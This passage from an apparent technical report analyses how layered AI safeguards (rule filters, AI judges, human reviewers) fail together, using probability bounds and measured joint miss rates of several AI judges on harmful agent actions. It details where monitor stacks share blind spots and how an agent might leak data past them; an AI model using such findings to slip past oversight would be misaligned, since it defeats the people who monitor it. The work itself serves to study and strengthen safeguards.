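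A full study of n layers needs two programs for the baseline and two for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or n(n − 1) + 2 in total. That is 8 programs for three layers, 22 for five and 92 for ten. The stack's failure paths affect only the sum that represents the risk, so the equations stay the same whatever those paths are. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) uses the same kind of program for the herd inspections, with slices of each input in place of misses and catches.

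The software guide *Probability bounds of logical expressions* describes a function for the programming language R that builds the linear program for the operator. It takes a target probability and a list of known ones, and returns the target's minimum and maximum possible values. It also accepts conditional probabilities and inequalities, so an operator could enter a solo miss rate as "between 8% and 12%".

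When the solo miss rates are known only as ranges, the equation for independence multiplies two unknowns, so the program is no longer linear. One can either repeat the calculation for many fixed pairs of solo miss rates or pinch to a conditional miss rate instead, such as "the judge misses 30% of the cases that the filter misses". The conditional rate keeps the program linear because it only fixes the ratio between two sums.

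The number of unknowns in the program doubles with every layer. Ten layers give 1,024, which ordinary software handles easily, but 20 give more than a million. Kaski and colleagues proved that finding the tightest interval for the chance that at least one event occurs is NP-hard, even when the inputs are only solo and pairwise probabilities. No known method is fast for every large instance of such a problem, and one is unlikely to exist. The result applies to stacks in which every layer must fail, because all the layers miss a case exactly when no layer catches it.

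This difficulty matters less for pinching, because a single known pair in such a stack needs only the short formula above. *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (Padmanabhan and Natarajan, 2019) also gives a compact program for the chance that at least k of n events occur when the known pairs link the events in a tree, without loops. Hard cases arise when an operator knows many pairs at once, and their values may contradict one another. With one pair, any joint miss rate between its Fréchet bounds is possible.

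For very large stacks, the operator could use faster calculations that give bounds guaranteed to contain the risk but wider than necessary. Ferson and colleagues describe several such calculations. Their bounds are safe for stating the risk but less safe for ranking pairs, because a pinch might appear valuable merely by reducing the excess width.

### The same layers with a different rule for blocking

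Suppose the filter, judge and reviewer now vote, and the system blocks an action only if at least two of them object. A company might do this because blocking on a single objection causes too many false alarms. Harm gets through whenever two or more layers miss it, so the risk in the linear program becomes x₁₁₀ + x₁₀₁ + x₀₁₁ + x₁₁₁.

The baseline interval is now 0% to 15%. The worst case is 10% + 5%, which occurs when the filter misses everything that either the judge or the reviewer misses, and the judge and the reviewer never miss the same case. Pinching each pair to independence reverses the earlier ranking.

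| Pinched pair | Interval when two misses are enough | Reduction | Reduction when all three must miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and judge | 2%–7% | 67% | 60% |
| Filter and reviewer | 1%–11% | 33% | 80% |
| Judge and reviewer | 0.5%–14.5% | 7% | 90% |

The judge and the reviewer drop from first place to last because the worst case no longer depends on them missing the same cases. Pinching them to independence forces a small overlap, which lowers the upper end by only half a percentage point. The filter and the judge come first because their possible overlap contributes 10 of the 15 points. If only 2% of cases get past both of them, the remaining risk must involve the reviewer, who misses 5%, so the total can't exceed 7%.

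### Two separate failure paths

In another example, an AI agent might leak confidential data by emailing it or by uploading it to a website. Layers A and B check the emails, while C and D check the uploads. In each harmful case, the agent tries both routes. The data leaks if A and B both miss or if C and D both miss, so the stack has two failure paths with no layer in common.

If every layer misses 10% of cases, each path could fail in up to 10% of cases. In the worst case, the two paths fail on different cases, so the risk is between 0% and 20%.

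Pinching A and B to independence fixes the risk from email at 1%. The total risk is then at least 1%. It is at most 1% + 10% = 11%, because whenever data leaks, either A and B both miss or C misses. The interval's width falls from 20 percentage points to 10, a 50% reduction. Pinching C and D has the same effect.

Every upper end from the linear program has a short proof like this one, which an operator can check without trusting the software. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2022) writes out the program that finds such proofs, called the dual, for the chance that at least k events occur. The dual gives a weight to each known rate. For every combination of misses, the weights that apply must add up to at least 1 if harm gets through and at least 0 if it doesn't. The sum of each rate times its weight is then an upper bound on the risk. For the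 11%, the joint miss rate of A and B has weight 1, as does C's solo miss rate, and everything else has weight 0.

Pinching a pair across the two paths narrows the interval much less. If A and C are independent, they both miss the same 1% of cases. Any leak requires a miss by A or by C, and at least one of them misses 10% + 10% − 1% = 19% of cases. The interval is therefore 0% to 19%, only 5% narrower than the baseline. In the baseline's worst case, A and C miss different cases, and independence rules that out by making their misses overlap slightly. Four of the six pairs in this stack cross the paths, so an operator who chose a pair at random would have a two-in-three chance of choosing a poor one.

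The differences are larger when the paths are unequal. Suppose A misses 20% of cases, B 10%, C 2% and D 1%. Email could then add up to 10 percentage points to the risk and uploads up to 1, so the baseline interval is 0% to 11%.

| Pinched pair | All layers miss 10% | Reduction | A 20%, B 10%, C 2%, D 1% | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%–20% | – | 0%–11% | – |
| A and B (email) | 1%–11% | 50% | 2%–3% | 91% |
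| C and D (uploads) | 1%–11% | 50% | 0.02%–10.02% | 9% |
| Best pair across the paths | 0%–19% | 5% | 0%–10.9% | 1% |

C and D have the lowest product of solo miss rates, at 0.02%. In a stack where every layer must fail for harm to occur, their dependence would be the first to measure. Here, measuring it narrows the risk interval only a tenth as much as measuring the dependence between A and B, because no dependence between C and D can add more than 1% to the risk.

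These results suggest first measuring dependencies within the failure path that has the largest worst-case contribution. A path's worst-case contribution is the lowest solo miss rate among its layers, so this is the path whose best layer is weakest. The operator can apply this rule without solving an optimization program.

For separate paths of two layers each, the rule is exact and doesn't depend on the assumed value. Measuring a path's only pair removes all the uncertainty about that path. If A and B both miss q of the cases, the risk lies between q and q + 1%, whether q is 0%, 2% or 10%, so the measurement always narrows the interval from 11 percentage points to 1.

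The reduction is harder to predict for longer paths, because measuring one pair gives the operator only part of the information about them. Suppose one path has three layers that each miss 10% of cases, and a separate path has two layers that each miss 6%. The baseline risk interval is 0%–16%. If two of the three layers are independent, measuring that pair shrinks the interval to 0%–7%, a 56% reduction. But if those two layers miss together in 8% of cases, the interval shrinks only to 0%–14%, a 12.5% reduction. Measuring the pair in the shorter path narrows the interval by 37.5% whatever the result. The rule can therefore choose the wrong pair when the largest path has three or more layers.

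### Layers that belong to several paths

The rule can also fail when paths share a layer. Suppose the company changes its email protection. A rule filter checks every email, and an AI judge escalates suspicious ones to a human reviewer, who makes the final decision. A harmful email gets out if the filter misses it and either the judge fails to escalate it or the reviewer would let it through. The two failure paths, filter and judge and filter and reviewer, therefore share the filter. Each of these three layers misses 10% of cases. Two classifiers still check the uploads, and each misses 8%.

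The baseline risk interval is 0% to 18%. Email has two failure paths that could each occur in 10% of cases, but together they contribute at most 10% because nothing gets out by email unless the filter misses it.

Pinching the two upload classifiers to independence narrows the risk interval more than pinching any other single pair. It gives an interval of 0.64% to 10.64%, a 44% reduction in width. Following the rule would instead mean measuring the filter with the judge or with the reviewer, since those paths have the largest worst case. Pinching the filter and the judge gives 1% to 18%, a reduction of less than 6%. The upper end stays at 18% because the reviewer might still let through everything the filter misses. Pinching the filter and the reviewer leaves the upper end unchanged for the same reason.

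The operator can do better by treating the judge and the reviewer as one layer, which fails if either of them does. Measuring how often this combined layer and the filter both fail removes all the uncertainty about email. The risk interval narrows from 18 percentage points to 8, a 56% reduction, whatever the result. The linear program can include this measurement because Hailperin's method accepts the probability of any logical combination of events. The measurement also takes less work than it seems to, since the reviewer needs to read only the emails that the filter missed and the judge escalated.

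Shared components can also cause errors in conventional fault tree analysis. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) assumes that all components fail independently, but one of its quick approximations still overstates the risk when failure paths share components.

A well-known engineering example shows the same effect. Ferson and colleagues recalculated a fault tree from a 1981 handbook for a tank that a pump fills with compressed air. In the model, the tank ruptures if it is faulty or if the relay that controls the pump fails. It also ruptures if the pressure switch fails together with at least one of three other components: a timer, a second relay or the on-switch. The pressure switch is therefore part of three failure paths.

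| Component | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|
| Tank | 5 |
| Pump relay | 30 |
| Pressure switch | 100 |
| Timer | 100 |
| Second relay | 30 |
| On-switch | 30 |

If all the failures are independent, the tank ruptures about 35 times per million uses. With no assumptions about dependence, the rate is between 30 and 135. Ferson and colleagues also tried a mixture of assumptions, including a weak correlation between failures of the pressure switch and failures of the other three components as a group, and found a rate very close to 35. When they dropped the assumption about that one correlation, the upper end rose to 135, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from that relationship.

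The six components form 15 pairs, and the method above gives how much pinching each pair to independence would narrow the interval. Pinching the pressure switch and the timer lowers the upper end to 95, which narrows the interval by 38%. Pinching the tank and the pump relay raises the lower end from 30 to 35, because their failures can no longer all coincide, and narrows the interval by 5%. Pinching any of the other 13 pairs narrows it by less than 0.01%.

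The rule identifies the right pair here, since the pressure switch and the timer form the path with the largest worst case that a dependence could change, but it greatly overstates the benefit. That path could contribute 100 of the 105 failures per million in the baseline width, yet pinching the pair removes only 40, because failures of the second relay and the on-switch could still coincide with as many as 60 of the pressure switch's failures. Pinching the pressure switch to independence from the timer, second relay and on-switch as a group would give an interval of 30 to 35 failures per million, a 95% reduction in width.

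Ferson and colleagues worked through the tree one gate at a time, applying the Fréchet bounds wherever two events combine. This gives the tightest interval for the tank because each component appears only once in the formula. If an analyst instead wrote out all five failure paths and added their worst cases, the pressure switch would count three times and the upper end would be 195. However, an analyst working gate by gate can't pinch only the dependence between the pressure switch and the timer, because the timer first combines with the other two components in its group. The linear program avoids both the triple counting and this restriction on pinching.

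*Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) repeats the tank calculation with component failure rates that are themselves uncertain, by 10% to 50% in either direction. The rupture rate is between 25 and 190.5 per million if the dependence is unknown, and between 29.5 and 40.5 if the components are independent. Learning that all the components are independent would therefore narrow the interval by 93%. Learning instead that every component's failure rate is exactly the middle of its range would give the earlier interval of 30 to 135, which is only 37% narrower than the interval with both unknown.

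## What has been measured about AI safeguards failing together

Pinching shows how much the risk interval would narrow if a dependence had a particular value, but not which values are realistic. Finding realistic values requires data from running several layers on the same cases, and such data are still scarce for AI safeguards. The most detailed come from Yang, who compared a rule filter with several AI judges. Studies of other AI judges and of AI-written programs help show which of Yang's results are likely to hold elsewhere.

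### Five layers and 560 harmful actions

Yang used 1,119 actions that an AI agent with access to tools might propose. Of these, 560 are labelled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn", and only the 560 count when measuring misses. One of the five layers is a set of 174 rules that each search the action's text for a pattern. The other four are general chat models acting as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Opus and Sonnet. The judges received each action without its human-written description, because the description often named the threat. No attacker adapted to the layers, so the results might not hold against someone trying to get past the whole stack.

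A layer misses a harmful action if it allows the action or only gives a warning. Yang counts escalations to a human in two ways. The lenient definition treats an escalation as a catch, assuming a reviewer would stop the action. The strict definition treats it as a miss, because the layer itself did not stop the action. The choice matters most for GPT-5.5, which escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions. It missed 8 under the lenient definition and 55 under the strict one. The table uses the strict definition, which suits a stack without a human reviewer.

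| Layers | Solo misses | Joint misses | Expected if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 78 and 55 | 10 | 7.7 | 0.04 |
| Rules and Haiku | 78 and 76 | 14 | 10.6 | 0.05 |
| Rules and Opus | 78 and 61 | 7 | 8.5 | −0.02 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 78 and 107 | 14 | 14.9 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 55 and 76 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 55 and 61 | 27 | 6.0 | 0.40 |
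| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 55 and 107 | 32 | 10.5 | 0.33 |
| Haiku and Opus | 76 and 61 | 35 | 8.3 | 0.45 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 76 and 107 | 52 | 14.5 | 0.50 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 61 and 107 | 53 | 11.7 | 0.60 |
| All five | – | 2 | 0.02 | – |

The median φ is 0.014 for the four pairs that include the rules and 0.430 for the six pairs of judges. Opus missed 61 actions, and Sonnet missed 53 of those (87%). The rules missed 7 of them (11%), slightly below their overall miss rate of 14%.

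Yang cites an earlier study of a seven-layer stack with φ between 0.30 and 0.75. But in a later version of that study, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) could not distinguish the φ for any pair of layers from the 0.62 correlation between two runs with no safeguard.

To compare pairs with different solo miss rates, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers. If g is the geometric mean of the solo miss rates, one layer of that quality would let through a share g of harmful actions, two independent layers would let through g², and so on. The number of layers that would produce the observed result is therefore

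equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For Opus and Sonnet, g is 14.4% and the joint miss rate is 9.5%, so the pair is worth 1.22 layers. Two independent layers would be worth exactly 2. Two layers whose misses overlapped completely would be worth 1, or slightly more if one missed more than the other. The pairs of judges are worth between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, and the pairs that combine the rules with a judge are worth between 1.86 and 2.09. All four judges together are worth only 1.65.

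The overlap also means that a layer's miss rate on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to the others. There were 32 actions that all three Anthropic judges missed. Adding GPT-5.5 would have stopped 13 of these, while adding the rules would have stopped 28, even though the rules miss more actions on their own. Yang also tried extra rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's misses from 78 to 62 but stopped none of the actions that any group of three judges had all missed.

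### How far the result for rules can be trusted

Yang could not establish independence, even though the median φ was only 0.014. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses one the rules caught. Independence gives a ratio of 1, and Yang decided in advance to count a pair as close enough if its 90% interval fell between 0.5 and 2. The interval for the rules and GPT-5.5 ran from 0.70 to 2.74, so GPT-5.5 might still be much more likely to miss an action that the rules missed. Only the interval for the rules and Sonnet fell within the limits, and that result was no longer significant after a correction for testing four pairs.

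The rules also had an advantage on most of these actions. Yang's project supplied all three collections, and its team had tuned the rules on one and added rules for missed cases from another. On the third collection, which covers cloud systems and other areas outside the rules' scope, the rule layer missed 46 of 87 harmful actions even by the lenient definition. Even if its misses were independent of a judge's, a layer with that miss rate would let through about half of the harmful actions the judge missed.

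A test on another team's collection of 558 risky code snippets gave a less favorable result. Every layer missed most of the snippets. The rules missed 431, and the three judges missed between 336 and 407 each. On the scale of equivalent layers, pairs of the rules and a judge were a little less than halfway from complete overlap to independence, and pairs of judges were only 11% to 19% of the way. Assuming that rules and judges are independent is therefore safer when the rules were written for the kind of harm in question.

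The difference in φ between the judge pairs and the pairs with the rules was more stable than the solo miss rates. When Yang repeated the main test with fixed model versions, Sonnet's misses fell from 107 to 31, mainly because an older version, Sonnet 4.6, replaced Sonnet 5. Yet φ stayed between 0.34 and 0.58 for the judge pairs and between −0.05 and 0.04 for the pairs with the rules. This is some reason to reuse φ, rather than a joint miss rate, when estimating dependence in a similar stack.

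### Judges from different companies

Using judges from different companies helps little in Yang's data. Pairs of Anthropic judges are worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers, and pairs of GPT-5.5 with an Anthropic judge are worth 1.34 to 1.44. This small gain is doubtful, because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with larger batches and no record of the settings. Yang later added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with better records, and ran it on 431 of the harmful actions. Its pairs with the other four judges are worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two Anthropic judges.

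Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same when judges had to choose the better of two responses. On 400 comparisons, the errors of frontier judges (the most capable models) had an average correlation of 0.42 between judges from different companies and 0.40 between Google Gemini models. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a higher correlation of 0.56, although each model was right more than 90% of the time. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, these three models' errors had a correlation of 0.60.

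Other measurements also find that coming from the same company has only a small effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Coming from the same company raised this rate by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of tasks, but 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder test. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models on estimation problems, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike.

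Pairing judges that differ in capability may reduce the overlap in their errors more than pairing judges from different companies. When Hossain and colleagues paired a frontier judge with a small open-weight judge (one whose parameters anyone can download), the average correlation fell to 0.07. Because the two error rates are so different, φ could not exceed about 0.5, but 0.07 is low even compared with that maximum. The small judges were wrong about a third of the time, though, so adding one could cause many false alarms in a system where any judge can block an action.

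Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capability rose. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy. A judge checking an agent built on a similar model may therefore approve the mistakes that the agent tends to make.

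Not every study finds strong overlap. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most models' errors correlated at about 0.90 across 62 tasks, but those of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, correlated at only 0.12. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compared five models that searched computer records for signs of an attack, and most false alarms came from only one or two of them. This is weak evidence about whether the safeguards in a stack miss the same attacks, because the comparison covered false alarms, not missed attacks. Still, these results are a reason to measure how much two judges' errors overlap before assuming that the overlap is strong.

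### Hard cases or shared blind spots

Two judges may miss the same actions because the cases are hard or because the judges share a blind spot. An operator would want to know which, since a judge with different training might fix a blind spot but would help less with hard cases.

Yang tried to separate the two causes. For each pair of judges, Yang measured an action's difficulty by the share of other layers that missed it, then calculated what share of the joint misses beyond those expected under independence came from differences in difficulty. The result was 62% when only the other two judges were used to measure difficulty and 48% when the rule layer was included. Under the lenient definition, the figures were 54% and 32%, and nothing in the data shows which estimate is right.

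One problem is that the method can attribute misses to the difficulty of the actions when a shared blind spot caused them. If all four judges have the same blind spot, the two outside the pair will miss the same actions as the pair, and the calculation will count those actions as difficult. Including the rules doesn't solve this, because what the rules miss is weak evidence of what judges find hard.

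Two other studies measured difficulty differently and attributed much less of the overlap to it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average φ was 0.391, close to Yang's median. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. One hundred people had also answered each question, and Kohli used their disagreement to measure difficulty. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or about 13% when the questions were divided more finely.

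Hossain and colleagues instead measured difficulty by the open-weight judges' errors. Adjusting for difficulty left the average correlation between frontier judges almost unchanged at 0.47. On the safety dataset, the correlation fell only from 0.42 to 0.38. The percentages from these studies describe different quantities, so they can't be compared directly with Yang's. But the studies suggest that frontier judges often share errors on cases that people or weaker models don't find especially hard.

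*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) offers a checklist for guessing where such errors might come from, listing six things that two AI components can share: training data, model lineage, training procedure and vendor, software tools and instructions, method of checking, and the standard they check against. A rule filter and an AI judge use different methods of checking, which fits Yang's results. Ghanem based the checklist on earlier research and did not test how much each item contributes, so it can be used to choose which pairs to suspect but not to estimate φ.

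### Programs written by AI

Researchers can also have several AI systems write programs for the same task and test whether changing the model or its instructions reduces shared failures. Engineers have long studied this idea as N-version programming, in which several programs written to the same specification run side by side and a majority vote decides the output.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's 1980s experiment with AI agents instead of students writing the programs. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the initial tests. Of a million further test cases, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared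 with about ten times for the students' programs.

Using different agents did not prevent programs from failing on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once. Many programs contained the same geometry mistake. They calculated the circle through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle enclosing them.

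Voting still reduced failures: single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would have been only about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting one bad program rather than from combining three good programs that fail independently.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested which differences matter most, using 12 models, 224 programming problems, five languages and three styles of prompt. On average, 66% of program pairs for a problem failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. This rose to 72% for edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. If harmful cases resemble edge cases more than ordinary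 ones, a test on typical inputs could understate how often safeguards fail together.

Majority voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that it would have achieved if the programs had failed independently, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Mixing prompt styles within a group made almost no difference (44%, compared with 42% for a single style). This suggests that running one judge twice with different instructions is a poor substitute for adding a second judge.

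The evidence on prompts is less clear for judges. Hossain and colleagues asked each of five open-weight models to judge responses in two formats. On one dataset, a model's judgments in the two formats shared fewer errors with each other than with other models' judgments, but on another dataset they shared more. Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, the opposite of the usual result for judges. An analyst can therefore expect substantial overlap between two AI judges' errors, but can't reliably predict from the judges' accuracy or prompts which pair will overlap most.

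### Beyond pairs

Measuring every pair of safeguards isn't enough to determine how often a whole stack fails. Chen proves that groups of three or more models can have the same individual error rates and the same pairwise correlations, yet differ in how often all of them are wrong. When 67 models attempted 330 mathematics problems, all of them failed on 17 (5.2%), but a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted only 2.3%. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems.

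In a small stack with strong dependence, pairwise counts can give a much narrower range for how often all the safeguards fail together. In Yang's data, the three pairs of Anthropic judges jointly missed 35, 52 and 53 actions. Together with the solo counts, these figures imply that between 27 and 35 actions got past all three judges. The actual number was 32.

The way layers are combined also affects how much their overlap weakens the stack. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A stack that blocks an action whenever any layer objects can act on a single correct objection that a majority vote would override, but it will also act on every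 layer's false alarms.

None of these studies measured how often a human reviewer misses the same harmful cases as an AI safeguard. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 with one another, far lower than those of the AI models it tested. But these figures don't measure how much a person's errors overlap with an AI judge's. That overlap could also depend on how a company organizes the review. Ghanem points out that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer judges independently. Anyone measuring this dependence should therefore show reviewers the same information they would see in the deployed system, including the judge's verdict if the system displays it.

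## How the assumed value of a dependence changes the ranking

An operator who pinches a dependence has to assume its value before anyone has measured it. Ferson and Tucker list the arbitrariness of this choice and the risk of gaming among the known pitfalls of pinching. If several parties have a stake in the ranking, one could choose values that put a favored study first or keep an unwelcome one off the list.

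### Trying many assumed values

Ferson and Tucker repeated their addition example with many different assumptions to see how much the results changed. Learning how A and B depend on each other had narrowed the bounds on their sum by 30.5% when they assumed independence, and the reduction stayed between 30.4% and 32.5% across the other dependences they tried. The reduction varied far more when they pinched A to a precise distribution and left the dependence unknown. The first distribution they tried gave 32.8%, but others that fit the same evidence gave anything from 0% to 65.6%.

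The wide range for A follows from how the area between the bounds is calculated. In this example, when the dependence is unknown, the area is the width of A's range plus 1, where the 1 comes from the uncertain mean of B. A could initially lie anywhere between 4 and 6, so the area is about 3. If the analyst assumes that A is spread evenly between 4.5 and 5.5, the area falls to 2, a reduction of a third. If A is always 5, the area falls to 1. But if A is spread evenly between 4 and 6, the area stays at 3, even though the analyst now knows A's exact distribution.

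The narrow range for the dependence does not carry over from sums to safeguards. Dependence can't change a sum's average, so the exact area is 2 under any assumed dependence, including independence, and the reduction is always a third. The small spread that Ferson and Tucker found probably comes from the rounding that also inflated their areas. For safeguards, the risk is the joint miss rate itself, which changes with the dependence.

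Ferson and Tucker call ranges found by simulation "inner bounds" because they lie inside the true range and may miss its extremes. Their simulations varied the correlation from −1 to 1 in a few mathematical families of dependence, but no simulation can sample all of the infinitely many ways two quantities can depend on each other.

This problem doesn't arise with two safeguard layers, because one number describes their dependence. If harm gets through only when every layer misses, raising the pair's joint miss rate never increases the reduction. An operator can therefore find the exact range by calculating the reduction at the two Fréchet bounds. In a stack with several failure paths, the smallest reduction may occur between those bounds, so the operator should also try values in between.

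### Ten pairs in a five-layer stack

Yang's test of a rule layer and four AI judges on 560 harmful actions lets us compare a pinching study with the truth. The figures below use the strict counts, which treat an escalation to a human as a miss. Suppose an action gets through only if all five layers miss it. GPT-5.5 missed the fewest actions, 55, so from the solo miss rates alone, an operator could say only that the risk was between 0% and 9.8% (55/560).

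If GPT-5.5 and Opus were independent, they would both miss about 55 × 61 / 560 = 6 actions, and the upper end of the interval would fall by 89%, from 55 actions to 6. But they both missed 27, so measuring this pair would narrow the interval by only 51%. The table gives the same comparison for all ten pairs, in the order predicted by assuming independence. Its third column assumes a φ of 0 between the rules and any judge, and 0.4 between two judges.

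| Pair | Predicted, assuming independence | Predicted, assuming φ by kind of pair | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 89% | 51% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 86% | 45% | 44% |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 86% | 86% | 82% |
| Haiku and Opus | 85% | 41% | 36% |
| Rules and Opus | 85% | 85% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 81% | 33% | 42% |
| Rules and Haiku | 81% | 81% | 75% |
| Opus and Sonnet | 79% | 29% | 4% |
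| Haiku and Sonnet | 74% | 19% | 5% |
| Rules and Sonnet | 73% | 73% | 75% |

If independence is assumed, GPT-5.5 and Opus rank first and the rules and Opus rank fifth, but the observed counts reverse those two places. Measuring GPT-5.5 and Opus would leave an operator with a risk interval of 0% to 4.8%, while measuring the rules and Opus would give 0% to 1.3%. The rules and Sonnet also move from last place under independence to a tie for third under the observed counts. For Opus and Sonnet, the reduction is 4%, not the 79% predicted under independence.

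Two of the ten pairs tie on the observed counts, so 44 of the 45 comparisons between pairs have a right answer. Assuming independence gives the right answer in 26 of them, and tossing a coin would give it in about 22.

The ranking fails because it depends only on the solo miss rates, while the true dependence differs greatly between pairs. The four pairs that include the rules are close to independent, and each prediction is within about 6 percentage points of the observed reduction. For the six pairs of judges, the predictions are 38 to 75 points too high.

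The same mistake appears, in the same direction and for the same reason, under Yang's lenient definition, which counts an escalation as a catch. GPT-5.5 then missed only 8 actions, so the baseline interval is 0% to 1.4%. If the safeguards are assumed to be independent, GPT-5.5 with Haiku and GPT-5.5 with Opus tie for first with a predicted reduction of 89%, just ahead of the rules with GPT-5.5 at 87%. The observed reductions are 25% for each of the tied pairs and 75% for the rules with GPT-5.5. These figures depend on very few joint misses.

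### Why one cautious value doesn't help

If we assume a φ of 0.4 for every pair instead of independence, the predicted reduction falls from 89% to 51% for GPT-5.5 and Opus, and from 85% to 41% for the rules and Opus. But all ten pairs stay in the same order, because this assumption, like independence, gives every pair the same φ.

Assuming the greatest possible overlap between two layers' misses leaves all ten pairs tied. Each pair then misses as many actions as its better layer misses alone, which is never fewer than the 55 that GPT-5.5 misses. The predicted reduction is therefore 0% for every pair. An operator who took this as the safe assumption would conclude that no measurement was worth making.

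Some AI papers insert one assumed correlation into a formula for the whole stack. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, proposes seven layers of protection for government chatbots and estimates how often a gradual attack over many messages would get past four of them. The assumed solo miss rates are 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, which multiply to 0.045%. To allow for correlated failures, Patil uses a heuristic with a factor ρ between 0 and 1:

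combined miss rate = (product of the solo miss rates)^(1 − ρ) × (highest solo miss rate)^ρ

Patil reports that all four layers miss 0.8%, 3.5% and 8.2% of attacks when ρ is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and describes these cases as ranging from optimistic to pessimistic but realistic. No measurement supports the three values of ρ. The 8.2% result is also impossible, because the strongest layer misses only 5% of attacks and the four layers together can't miss more than that. The formula can exceed this limit because its result moves toward the weakest layer's miss rate of 30% as ρ rises. The reported figures also don't match the formula, which gives 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.3%.

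Patil argues that correlations should be low because layers borrowed from different fields examine different features of a message. But the allowance of at most 15% for attacks that could defeat any kind of layer comes from counting attack types in a list. Trying several values of ρ can show whether a conclusion about the whole stack still holds if the layers are somewhat correlated, but it can't help an operator choose which pair to measure first, because every pair is given the same ρ.

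### A value for each kind of pair

Assuming a φ typical of each kind of pair works better. The ranking in the third column of the table uses this method and puts all four pairs with the rules ahead of all six pairs of judges, as the observed counts do. It gets 41 of the 44 comparisons right. Measuring the top-ranked pair, the rules and GPT-5.5, would narrow the interval by 82%, compared with 87% for the best pair. Raising the assumed φ for pairs of judges from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the predictions for those pairs but doesn't change the order.

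This test is partly circular because the assumption that rules and judges have a φ near 0 comes from the same 560 actions as the observed reductions. Good predictions for those pairs are therefore expected. The value for judges has more independent support, because Kohli and Hossain et al. both found averages close to 0.4 on other tasks.

The assumed value of 0 for the rules may also be wrong. Under the lenient definition, the median φ between the rules and the judges is −0.08 in one of Yang's three collections, 0.09 in another and 0.10 in the third, although it is close to 0 when the collections are combined. With a φ of 0.1, the predicted reduction for the rules and Opus falls from 85% to 74%. All four pairs that include the rules still rank above the best pair of judges, with predicted reductions of at least 59% against 51%.

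The risky code snippets that Yang took from another team allow a fairer test, since they are different cases. Some algebra turns Yang's scale from complete overlap to independence into a formula for the joint miss rate:

joint miss rate = smaller solo miss rate × (larger solo miss rate)^t

A t of 0 means the overlap is complete and the second layer adds nothing, while a t of 1 means the layers are independent. On the snippets, t was between 0.43 and 0.49 for the rules paired with a judge and between 0.11 and 0.19 for two judges.

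Applying the middle of each range, 0.46 and 0.15, to the five-layer stack gives these predictions:

| Pair | Predicted from the code snippets | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 60% | 82% |
| Rules and Opus | 55% | 87% |
| Rules and Haiku | 44% | 75% |
| Rules and Sonnet | 34% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus (best pair of judges) | 28% | 51% |

The predictions are all too low, but their order is nearly right, and the rules again come first. So the ranking by kind of pair doesn't require having seen the 560 actions, though it still depends on the particular layers, because Yang used the same rules and the same three families of Anthropic models on the snippets. A different rule filter might miss more of what its judges also miss, and only data from other stacks could show how often that happens.

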